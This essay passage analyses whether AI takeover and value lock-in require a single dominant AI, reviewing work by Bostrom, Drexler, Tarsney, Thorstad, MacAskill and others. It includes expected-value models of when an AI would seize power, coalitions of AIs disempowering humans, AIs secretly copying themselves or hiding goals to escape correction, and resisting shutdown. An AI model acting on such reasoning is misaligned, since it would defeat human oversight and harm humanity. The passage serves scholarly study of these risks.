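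If a team designs a single program around one goal, it is reasonable to expect its parts to be loyal. But a superintelligent system might not be like that, and Bostrom gives no argument that it would be. If its parts had conflicting aims, the system would find it harder to stay ahead and would have more reason to hesitate before seizing power. The winner's unity is therefore partly an assumption of the argument for a single dominant power, so the argument can't be used to establish it.

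Copies of one AI may also serve many different owners, which is why Grace wrote that even an extremely capable AI may not be a "strategic unit". A company might sell its AI to many organizations and adapt each copy to the buyer's goals. The AI would then have taken over the world "in some sense", she wrote, but the actual agents would be acting on behalf of much of society. If both sides in a lawsuit use the same AI to write their arguments, the company that made it benefits, but the AI isn't pursuing a common plan.

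The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more detailed alternative to the single agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task such as designing a chip or translating a book. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any one program repeatedly rewriting itself. Together, the services could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, including supplying agents for particular jobs. Drexler accepted that AI could improve very quickly and become superhuman at practically everything, but he denied that this requires a single mind with its own plans for the world.

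If Drexler is right, step 3 has no obvious agent to form a singleton. People could still use the services to seize power, but the danger would then come from those people rather than from an AI agent.

One objection to Drexler's account is that customers may prefer systems that can carry out long projects with little supervision, because managing hundreds of separate services takes work. Companies already sell AI agents for such projects, so the market isn't limited to narrow tools. But Drexler's account allows for agents, and today's agents work for many different customers. That fits Grace's picture better than it fits a single AI with perfectly loyal parts.

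A stronger reply is that copies might act as one agent even if they have different owners. If every copy ultimately wants as many paperclips as possible, none of them cares which copy makes them. They could cooperate without a contract, since none would gain by cheating the others. Bostrom gives a similar example on page 119, where an AI accepts its own shutdown because it expects its programmers to build a successor with much the same goal. The customers might discover too late that they didn't control their copies. A participant in Grace's discussion suggested that an AI might even create altered copies of itself that would count as separate entities, so that nobody could hold it accountable for what they did.

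Whether copies would cooperate like this depends on what their goals refer to. Another of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose final goal is to maximize "your future reward signal". If someone copies this AI, the goal has the same wording in each copy, but "your" refers to a different machine. Each copy wants a high reward signal for itself, so they may compete for computers and electricity. Copies of an AI that wants to survive as an individual may compete for the same reason. Copies may also develop different goals if their owners train them further for different jobs, and even copies that want the same thing may disagree about how to get it if they have different information.

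Several AIs could also join forces without being copies of one another. In a review of Bostrom's book, Bayesian Investor (2014) found it unclear how much of the later discussion depended on a single winner, and wanted more attention to whether several AIs might become a singleton and whether people could influence this. Bostrom's definition allows this, because a singleton can contain many agents with different aims. But the AIs would have to keep bargaining, and the result might be a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone, so it would be a mistake to predict the group's behaviour by asking what one paperclip maximizer would do.

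### Rivals who don't wait

Other countries might also stop the leader before its advantage became decisive. Bostrom expected governments to take over promising projects on their own territory, and wrote that a powerful state might steal a foreign project or, failing that, destroy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments make such sabotage the basis of deterrence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discourages nuclear powers from attacking one another.

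Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals might start with covert operations to disrupt the AI's training, and might go as far as bombing data centres. They would have reason to act whether or not they expected the leader to keep control of its AI, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone and a controlled one would leave them at the leader's mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI superpowers are already in this situation, and recommend making it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and making them more open to scrutiny.

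*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the danger by examining the case for a race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But then every other government would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack first. A state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think such a large project would probably be impossible to hide. They also note that a commission of the US Congress publicly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, so rivals almost certainly know of the idea.

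They don't conclude that war is inevitable, because they think superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", in which both sides would rather hold back and each races only if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. So if the two sides could reliably check on each other, they might agree not to build superintelligence, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage.

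Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could gain such an advantage despite its rivals only if its AI produced a very rapid leap in military power and also undermined nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can protect itself without being able to win a war, as long as it can credibly threaten more damage than the attacker is willing to accept, and the loss of one major city might be enough.

That makes the leader's task very demanding. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one. If these chances are independent, the leader has about a 37 per cent chance of disabling them all (0.99¹⁰⁰), which leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance against each warhead, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one survived. In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent. The leader might disable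 every warhead at once by cutting the rival's communications, or it might miss a submarine and all the warheads on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several technologies that might make this task easier. AI might find submarines hidden in the oceans, locate every mobile missile launcher on land, or improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues present these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are or how long the equipment would take to build. Even if a superintelligence designed a perfect missile shield in an afternoon, someone would still have to manufacture and deploy it, and other countries would see it happening.

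But the leader might not need to defeat nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lesser kind of superiority, "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. One of their examples is a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A country also can't easily use nuclear weapons against the propaganda campaign that Bostrom imagines, especially if most of its citizens have come to agree with the propaganda.

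Timing is a problem for any plan to stop the leader. A rapid leap gives the leader its best chance of a decisive advantage and gives rivals the least time to notice and respond. They might have to attack based on a forecast, before the dangerous system existed. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies might miss the signs, or that politicians might ignore their warnings. An attack that only delayed the leader might put the attacker in front, in which case the race would still have a winner.

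Deterrence also works differently if the leader is an AI that has escaped its makers' control. A government fears losing its cities, but an AI with strange goals might care only about having enough computers and electricity to keep running. Threats to bomb its data centres could still restrain it if it depended on them and its opponents knew where they were. If it had secretly copied itself elsewhere, its own government might know as little about the copies as other governments did, and a foreign power would have nobody to threaten.

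## Seeking power with and without rivals

Rivals can prevent an AI from taking everything, and they can also change whether it has reason to try. Step 5 of the classic argument is that an AI with strange goals has reason to take all the resources it can reach. This step relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom stated for "a wide range of situations" as well as a wide range of goals. But his argument for unlimited acquisition in *The Superintelligent Will* covers only a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he warned that competition might change the result.

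### Which goals need a singleton

Bostrom discusses five things that agents with different final goals have reason to want, and his case for two of them doesn't involve a singleton. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives. It will also do more for its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has reason to protect the goal from changes. Both arguments apply equally to a lone AI and to one among a thousand. Bostrom thinks protecting the goal is more basic for software than survival, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to last.

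Rivals could make an AI more willing to change its goals. If other agents don't trust it, it may miss out on good deals. Bostrom suggests that it might add keeping its promises to its final goals and let the others verify the change. A singleton has no equals to bargain with, so it would have much less reason to do this.

Bostrom is more cautious about whether an agent would want to become more intelligent. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may not need to be clever itself. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom says greater intelligence would be very valuable only in a "special case", where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, perhaps gaining a decisive advantage. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib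 (2026) argues that AI self-improvement is much less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume.

Better technology also has drawbacks, and whether it is worth having depends on who you are. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms had good reason to, since the looms would make their skills worthless. Bostrom writes that a "superintelligent singleton" would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. He notes that it would lack one common reason for developing technology, an arms race, because it would have no rivals.

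His argument about resources is mostly about how little effort it would take to acquire them. Once an agent can build a self-copying probe, launching one could eventually let it settle a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet might do this, since it would take so little effort and the extra matter could strengthen its defences. Similarly, an AI with a limited paperclip target has reason to keep checking its total only if it gives up nothing to get the extra resources.

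Resources are harder to acquire when others want them too. Bostrom says that agents competing with others "of similar powers" may not find it worthwhile to expand, and that a latecomer may discover that its competitors have already claimed everything within reach. He adds that strategic considerations may be "important qualifications" to his examples, in ways nobody yet fully understands.

This isn't a flaw in the classic argument as Bostrom presents it, because the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage by the time he applies the thesis in chapter 8 of his book. But anyone who gives up step 3 and wants to keep step 5 needs a new argument for step 5.

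### Trade or seize

An agent that can trade peacefully for a share *s* of all resources could instead try to seize everything, which succeeds with probability *p* and leaves it with nothing if it fails. If every unit of resources is worth the same to the agent, trading is worth *s* and seizing is worth *p*, so it seizes when *p* is greater than *s*. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, four times as much is worth only twice as much. Trading is then worth √*s*, and the agent seizes only when *p* is greater than √*s*.

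If trading would give an agent a tenth of everything, the linear agent needs a better than 10 per cent chance of success before it would try to seize everything, and the square-root agent needs a better than 32 per cent chance, approximately. With no peers, each might have a 95 per cent chance, so both would try.

Now suppose the agent has nine equals. An even split would give it a tenth of everything, and in a free-for-all it might also expect to win one time in ten. But the other nine could band together against whoever attacks first, so say its chance of winning by attacking is only 5 per cent. Both kinds of agent now prefer to trade, although their goals are the same as before.

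| Situation | Chance of success | Linear agent | Square-root agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 95% | Seizes (0.95 against 0.10) | Seizes (0.95 against 0.32) |
| Nine equals, acting alone | 5% | Trades (0.05 against 0.10) | Trades (0.05 against 0.32) |
| Six of the ten attack the other four and split the winnings | 95% | Joins (0.16 against 0.10) | Joins (0.39 against 0.32) |

When the agent has no peers, how its values scale with resources hardly matters. Even if value grew only with the fortieth root of resources, trading would be worth about 0.944 of the value of having everything, and the agent would still prefer a 95 per cent chance of getting everything. This helps explain why Bostrom could make strong claims about singletons while knowing little about their goals. Such an agent would hold back only if the deal satisfied it almost completely or if failure were worse than ending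 up with nothing.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, discussed the intermediate cases, where an AI might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. He argued that lowering an AI's chance of success also weakens its motive to fight. In the example, cutting the chance from 95 to 5 per cent lowers the risk of a takeover to below 5 per cent, because the agent no longer tries. Shulman also suggested building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gains by cooperating and what it would gain by successful aggression.

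More recent proposals develop this idea. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, for example by preferring a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, people could often pay it not to rebel. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses AIs that want something easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, but warns that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still pose a high risk of taking control. The top row of the table shows why: an AI that is nearly certain to succeed has little reason to accept a small payment unless it gives the AI nearly everything it wants.

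The usual objection is that some of an AI's wants will have no limit. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this to a person who wants only so much oxygen but would keep improving the world for as long as it was easy. One limitless want makes the whole set limitless, but an agent can want more without limit and still refuse to gamble for it. The square-root agent, for example, always prefers more resources but turns down a 5 per cent chance of getting them all. The objection is strongest when taking more is easy, as it usually is for an agent without rivals.

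An agent's neighbours may be hard to rob even if they are weaker than it is. On his website Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro pointed out that some problems seem much easier to pose than to solve, and suggested that this could let weaker entities coexist with stronger ones. For example, encrypting a file takes far less computing power than breaking the encryption, though encryption wouldn't protect anyone from a physical attack.

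### When the equals join forces

Peers reduce the chance that any one agent can win alone, but they are also potential allies. Ten agents with equal shares already have all the resources between them, so they can't all gain by attacking together. But suppose six are AIs and four are states run by people. If the AIs attack together with a 95 per cent chance of success and plan to divide everything evenly, each can expect about 0.16 of the resources, more than the 0.1 it gets from trading, and the square-root agents would join the attack too.

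The coalition is less reckless than a lone AI would be. Its members already own 60 per cent of everything, so the linear agents need more than a 60 per cent chance of success, and the square-root agents need about 77 per cent. If people owned less, the AIs would need even better odds, because they would have less to gain. But people who owned almost nothing might also be nearly helpless, and then the odds could be good enough.

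The calculation also assumes that each AI expects to receive its share. After winning, four of the six could turn on the other two, just as Bostrom's hundred plotters could keep excluding one another. A coalition could replace the singleton in step 5 only if the AIs could make agreements that prevent this.

### What random goals can predict

The example fixes the agent's values in advance, but the thesis is supposed to hold even if we know nothing about them. Several philosophers have recently tried to find out how much we can predict in that case.

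Gallow begins *Instrumental Divergence* by arguing that showing resources would be useful to an AI doesn't show that pursuing them would be rational for it. Having a lot of money would help him achieve many of his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Some people reply that the costs would be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the superintelligence's desires.

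He then imagines a superintelligence called Sia and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that she is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, but that she has three biases when she has more options or makes a series of choices. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires in many simple cases, and to choose acts that allow more choices later.

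Gallow shows that the bias towards later choices is not a bias towards power or survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a random Sia will probably play. Getting rid of people might also leave her with fewer choices, because agents tend to force decisions on one another. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

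His results are so modest partly because the random desires he considers have very little structure. He assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much she likes another. If she loves a world with a million paperclips, she might therefore hate one with a million and one. An agent that wanted paperclips would like both, and it could use steel and electricity to reach either. So Gallow has a good answer to people who reason from total ignorance, but his results are less informative about an AI that wants more of some physical thing.

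Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds somewhat more truth in the thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one path offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If the path widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take that path, even at a small enough risk of something bad.

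Real choices are rarely this simple, because most options close off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter, leaving each of the others at a twelfth. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest should take the first path, because it is then certain to be content. An agent that wants just one outcome should take the second, because its chance of success is then a quarter instead of a ninth. So no ranking of the two paths by power predicts both agents' choices.

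This difficulty largely disappears for an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, if it maximizes expected utility, it could do no better than absolute power. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as an agent's options change. In a world of many powers where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what AIs will do. He therefore separates the two cases much as the trade-or-seize example does, but without assuming particular values for the agent.

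Tarsney's finding requires that an agent have a good chance of getting near-absolute power. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of ruling the world is not close to having absolute power. Tarsney also makes exceptions for agents that are already doing very well without more power and for cases where seeking it has serious drawbacks. Absolute power in his sense is more than a singleton has by definition, since a singleton could fend off challengers and still be unable to reverse the ageing of the Sun. The result supports step 3 as much as step 5, because it implies that an AI close to dominating the world has a reason to gain full control.

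Tarsney's model treats everything the agent doesn't control as a chance event with a fixed probability, so no rival can think ahead or respond to the agent's plans. Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, a group is ordering a pizza, and everyone is so meek that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from anyone else. Once people want different toppings and refuse to give way, any power one person gains over the order has to come partly from the others.

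### How much power, and at what price

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad asks whether the thesis is strong enough to support a prediction of catastrophe. Like Gallow, he distinguishes claims about what would help an agent from claims about what it would pursue. He also identifies a third claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

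He applies this test to a well-known theorem. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved that, in certain simple environments, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to keep its options open. An agent that is switched off stays in one state for ever, so most reward assignments favour staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents.

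Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that the step from there to disempowering humanity needs its own argument. He also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If we count options the same way, most reward assignments would now send the agent to Dreamland, which would be an easy solution to the problem of disempowerment. If a clever agent would instead see the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original result gives little reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

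This is a good objection to the theorem, but his point about scruples depends on how much power is available. If the linear agent also disliked disempowering people, but had no peers and a 95 per cent chance of success, it would still seize everything unless it considered the harm about nine-tenths as bad as having all the resources would be good. Among nine equals, it would have no reason to seize everything even if it didn't care about people at all. So an AI among equals might behave well without any scruples, but mild scruples might not be enough to restrain a potential singleton.

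Thorstad could answer that future AIs may have much more than mild decency. He notes that language models show good moral understanding, and reports that he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave the right reasons. An answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real opportunity, but it weakens the assumption that a powerful AI would take an instruction to speed up cancer research so literally.

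### Why rivals might make an AI more aggressive

Rivals have so far mostly made seizing power less attractive, but they can also make holding back more dangerous. The trade-or-seize example assumed that an agent that trades keeps its tenth of the resources for good. Suppose instead that it will later lose that share to somebody else's attack with probability *r*. Trading is then worth only 0.1 × (1 − *r*) to the linear agent, so a 5 per cent chance of seizing everything is the better bet if *r* is more than one half. For the square-root agent, *r* would have to be more than about 84 per cent.

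These fears can reinforce each other, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Ten agents that would all rather trade could then end up at war, even though each has little chance of winning.

Competition also makes waiting riskier. A singleton could leave the asteroid belt alone for a century and still claim it later, but an AI with rivals might have to claim it now, even if it has no immediate use for it. In the LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, one participant argued that AIs with long time horizons might all follow whatever strategy gains the most resources, and postpone acting on their particular values until they could make secure agreements with one another. A slightly kind AI would then behave much like an unkind one for a very long time.

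Rivalry could also change an AI's reason for harming people. A commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that killing most humans to win a conflict was a more plausible motive for a weak AI than for a very powerful one. A sufficiently advanced civilization could protect itself from human interference with less than a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for keeping people alive might be enough to save them. A singleton with that preference might therefore spare people whom an AI fighting for survival would not.

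*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposing view. It draws on examples from nature to argue that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. Because this claim concerns agents that are each powerful, it is more reassuring about relations between AIs than about people, who may be the weakest party. The fear of attack also gives AIs a reason to build defences and enforce agreements, so the outcome depends on whether defending a share requires fewer resources than taking someone else's.

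AIs with equally powerful rivals could also seek power without trying to seize everything. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people could lose control because some AIs are capable enough or because enough separate failures add up. Suppose an agent with a tenth of all resources has a 95 per cent chance of raising its share to 0.11, and loses everything if it fails. An agent that values resources linearly would try it, and one that values them by their square root would narrowly decline. If failure only reduced the agent's share to 0.09, both would try. If many AIs took small amounts from people in this way, people could end up with very little even though no AI had ever judged a takeover worth attempting.

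## Which claims about value lock-in need a singleton

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values, or one settlement between several, governs the future and nobody can change it any longer. It is narrower than permanent loss, which might also happen if many AIs each took a little from people until people had almost nothing, without any single set of values winning.

A virus that killed every human would also cause a permanent loss, but it would not impose any values. Even then, the future might not stay empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Lock-in can also happen without loss. For example, a world that permanently abolished slavery would have locked in a value that most people would welcome.

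Warnings about lock-in often combine four claims: that one set of values will govern everything within reach, that it will do so forever, that people will get only one chance to choose it, and that a slightly wrong choice will destroy nearly all the value the future could have had. Someone can believe any of these without believing the others, and not all of them need a singleton.

### What counts as lock-in

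The term "lock-in" suggests that change is impossible. MacAskill thinks this misses one of the central cases, a ruler who could change the laws at any time but never does. Defining lock-in as any state that very probably persists doesn't help much, because a society could be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust in which nothing stays the same for long.

He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run state drops sharply. Suppose that twenty moral codes each have a 5 per cent chance of prevailing, and then a war leaves only two that could still prevail. The war was a lock-in event, even though nobody can yet tell which of the two will win.

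Under the 2022 definition, global value lock-in has happened once all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. This allows for several powerful actors with different values. An online post, *What is lock in*, reports that Riedel used a narrower definition in 2021, in which an AI singleton with unchanging values locks those values in. The 2021 definition therefore makes a singleton part of what lock-in means, while the 2022 definition leaves open whether lock-in requires one.

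### One set of values everywhere

The claim that one set of values will govern the whole accessible future needs a singleton. If two powers with different aims each held half of that future, neither set of values would govern all of it. But Bostrom counts universal agreement on basic values as a singleton, so the claim doesn't need an AI or any other ruler.

People would probably not reach such agreement by themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, points out that people with very different outlooks agree on health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they want for its own sake. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might aim for a life of undifferentiated bliss. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences might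 consider that life poor, because it would contain hardly any preferences to satisfy.

Today's agreement may also be shallower than it looks, because people have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. People's views may diverge much more as they reflect further, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

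The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection takes people in more or less arbitrary directions. If good moral arguments lead everyone towards the same conclusions, further reflection would bring their views closer, and superintelligent advisers might speed this up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advisers could correct factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning, but doubt that this would be enough to produce agreement, because people start from different moral views and trust different ways of reflecting on them.

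Agreement might also result from design. People will be able to choose what the AIs they build want, and perhaps eventually what their own children want. MacAskill suggests that this could deprive a society of a source of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones bring better ideas. If the same is true of morality, people who design their successors to share the prevailing norms could stop those norms from changing. This could happen without a dictator if millions of parents and companies each preferred to create minds that agree with them.

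### Keeping a constitution for a billion years

A singleton is not enough to make one set of values govern the whole future permanently. Bostrom wrote in his 2005 note that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challengers from emerging. That would keep the singleton in power, but its values could still change. A democratic world republic, for example, could last a billion years while its voters changed its goals every four years.

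So the singleton's goals would have to be stable as well. An AI has reason to protect its goals, but it also needs a method. MacAskill summarises one that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AI to understand it and want to enforce it. All military and police robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. The rulers keep copies of the AI in several places in case one is destroyed. The AIs that do the daily work will learn and change, so the rulers periodically reload the original to check that the others' goals have stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

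Storing the goals accurately looks like the easy part. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in any year, and once a year any corrupted copies are restored to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that at least two are corrupted in the same year is about 3 in a million, so this arrangement would probably fail within a million years. With eleven copies, the chance that six or more are corrupted in the same year is less than one in a million over a billion years.

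Keeping the meaning of the goals the same is harder. Eventually there will be cases that the constitution's writers never imagined, such as whether a person who exists in fifty digital copies gets fifty votes. An original copy of the AI that has learned nothing since its creation may not understand the question. If it studies the new world until it does, it may change in the process, and the rulers would then need another way to check whether its interpretation is still faithful to the original. The method would also preserve any mistake in the AI's original understanding of the constitution.

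Defenders can reply that an AI could keep learning facts while its goals stay fixed, as a doctor can learn about new drugs and still care about patients. That may be possible, but it is an assumption about how future AIs will work, and having a singleton doesn't make it true.

Permanent lock-in also requires that no independent colonies or aliens ever reach the singleton, or that they can't do much when they arrive. MacAskill thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

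Settling the galaxy could also make it harder for a singleton to last, because it could create its own rivals. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so distant settlements couldn't ask for instructions whenever something unexpected happened. Each would need its own copy of the enforcing AI, and if the goals of some copies drifted, the singleton might split into several powers with different aims.

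Bostrom's definition seems to require that a singleton can prevent every threat to its existence, and Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that no agency can do this. The universe may run out of usable energy, tear itself apart or collapse, or a change in the state of empty space could spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. This is a fair objection to the word "perpetually", but it hardly affects lock-in, because if one set of values governs until the universe ends, nobody ever replaces it.

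Unforeseen threats that destroy the regime but leave other people or AIs alive are more important. History is full of them, so it is natural to expect more. MacAskill replies that change can stop, as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Much of the upheaval so far has come from the deaths of leaders, new inventions and foreign competitors. But digital minds need not age, a civilization could eventually discover all the technology there is, and a world government would have no foreign competitors.

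This gives a reason to expect much more stability than in the past, but lasting a billion years would take an extraordinary amount. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each century has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. For an even chance of lasting a billion, that risk would have to fall to about 1 in 14 million per century, including the risk from causes that nobody has thought of. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years, lists that claim among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

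A regime wouldn't need to achieve such stability at the start. Suppose a world government is very likely to stay in power for 10 years, and uses that time to make another 20 very likely, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough from one period to the next. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of surviving the 27 periods that add up to 1.3 billion years. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

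### Treaties and borders

Several powers could also lock in a settlement without any of them defeating the rest. MacAskill imagines two countries that sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to enforce it. Each country would have to verify the goals of the other's AIs, which would take great advances in understanding how AIs work internally. Both might find the arrangement worthwhile, since wars and trade conflicts are expensive.

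Whether such a treaty would be a singleton depends on how much it covers. Every major power might sign one that settles borders and taxes, binds all their armies, and leaves no member able to withdraw. Its enforcement system could defeat any threat to its supremacy and would control major features of the world, which is what Bostrom requires of a singleton. The members could still disagree about almost everything else. So anyone who offers this treaty as an example of lock-in without a singleton must be taking "singleton" to mean a single ruler.

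A narrower treaty might not be a singleton. If it only banned torture, with AIs enforcing the ban and no way to repeal it, it could lock in that one value and leave the rest of the future open. But its enforcers would need enough power to stop any government that wanted to break the ban, and they might gain wider control in the process. MacAskill warns that if the world committed itself to only a few minimal moral norms, these could lead to much more extensive lock-in over time.

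Lock-in could also happen without any agreement if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways around them. MacAskill argues that if defenders still have the advantage once there is nothing left to invent, the division of territory at that point could last indefinitely.

He thinks this could happen between stars. The Sun probably gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every galaxy beyond it. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. If nobody could dislodge the first arrivals, whoever was most powerful when settlement began could keep the stars for ever. Auctioning the stars would similarly favour whoever was richest at the time.

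This world has no singleton, even in Bostrom's broad sense, because nobody could make all the settlers cooperate. But strong defence alone locks in only the borders. The people or AIs behind each border could still change their minds, sell their stars or give them away. To lock in values too, each settlement would have to keep its own values stable, and it would face the same difficulties as a singleton. An attacker who couldn't conquer a settlement might also still change its values by sending persuasive messages.

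### One chance to get it right

The claim that people get only one chance to choose an AI's goals doesn't require a singleton, only that the choice can't be reversed. In 1935 Australia released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging its sugar cane. The toads spread, and nobody has been able to get rid of them since. The only chance to reconsider was before the release, even though the toads never gained control of the country.

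An AI could likewise become impossible to correct even if it couldn't dominate anyone. It might copy itself to computers its makers can't find, or become so useful to some government that the government protects it. If this happens before its makers can discover and repair a mistake in its goals, they get only one chance to get those goals right. Suppose discovery and repair take six months. The makers could fix several mistakes if the AI needs three years to get beyond correction, but none if it needs a week. Discovery takes longer if the AI hides its goals while it is weak, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

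"Sudden" here means too fast for people to notice and respond. A slow process could also use up the only chance, as in lock-in escape velocity. If each step of a regime's consolidation looks modest and temporary, people may pass the point of no return years before anyone recognises that they have.

Rivals affect how much is at stake in one mistake. Suppose that ten equally powerful AIs can no longer be corrected, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of having bad goals. The chance that at least one is bad is about 65 per cent, so if a single bad AI could cause disaster, ten AIs would be much more dangerous than one. If the good AIs could contain the bad ones whenever they weren't outnumbered, the chance of disaster would fall to about 1 in 7,000. The second figure depends heavily on the AIs' goals being independent. If their developers all used the same flawed training method,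 all ten might turn out bad.

A singleton also doesn't have to leave people with only one chance. If it let them amend its constitution and obeyed the amendments, they would have as many chances as they wanted.

### When a slightly wrong goal ruins everything

Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) and elsewhere that human values are complicated and that a future that left some of them out could be worthless. This idea has become known as the fragility of value, and his usual example is boredom. An AI that had learned everything people care about except their dislike of repetition might work out the single best experience anyone could have and then repeat it for ever.

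How much an omission matters depends on how values combine. Suppose that a good future contains ten goods, such as friendship, knowledge and novelty, and that an AI divides all its resources equally among nine of them. The total value is zero if we multiply the ten amounts together, but about 95 per cent of the maximum if we add their square roots.

"Slightly wrong" can also mean that an AI has the right list of values but gives one of them too little weight. Even if we calculate total value by multiplying the amounts of ten goods, an AI that gives one good half its proper share and divides the difference among the other nine loses only about 19 per cent. The boredom example depends on the AI leaving out a value entirely and on its having great power, since a weak AI that didn't care about novelty would leave most existing novelty in place.

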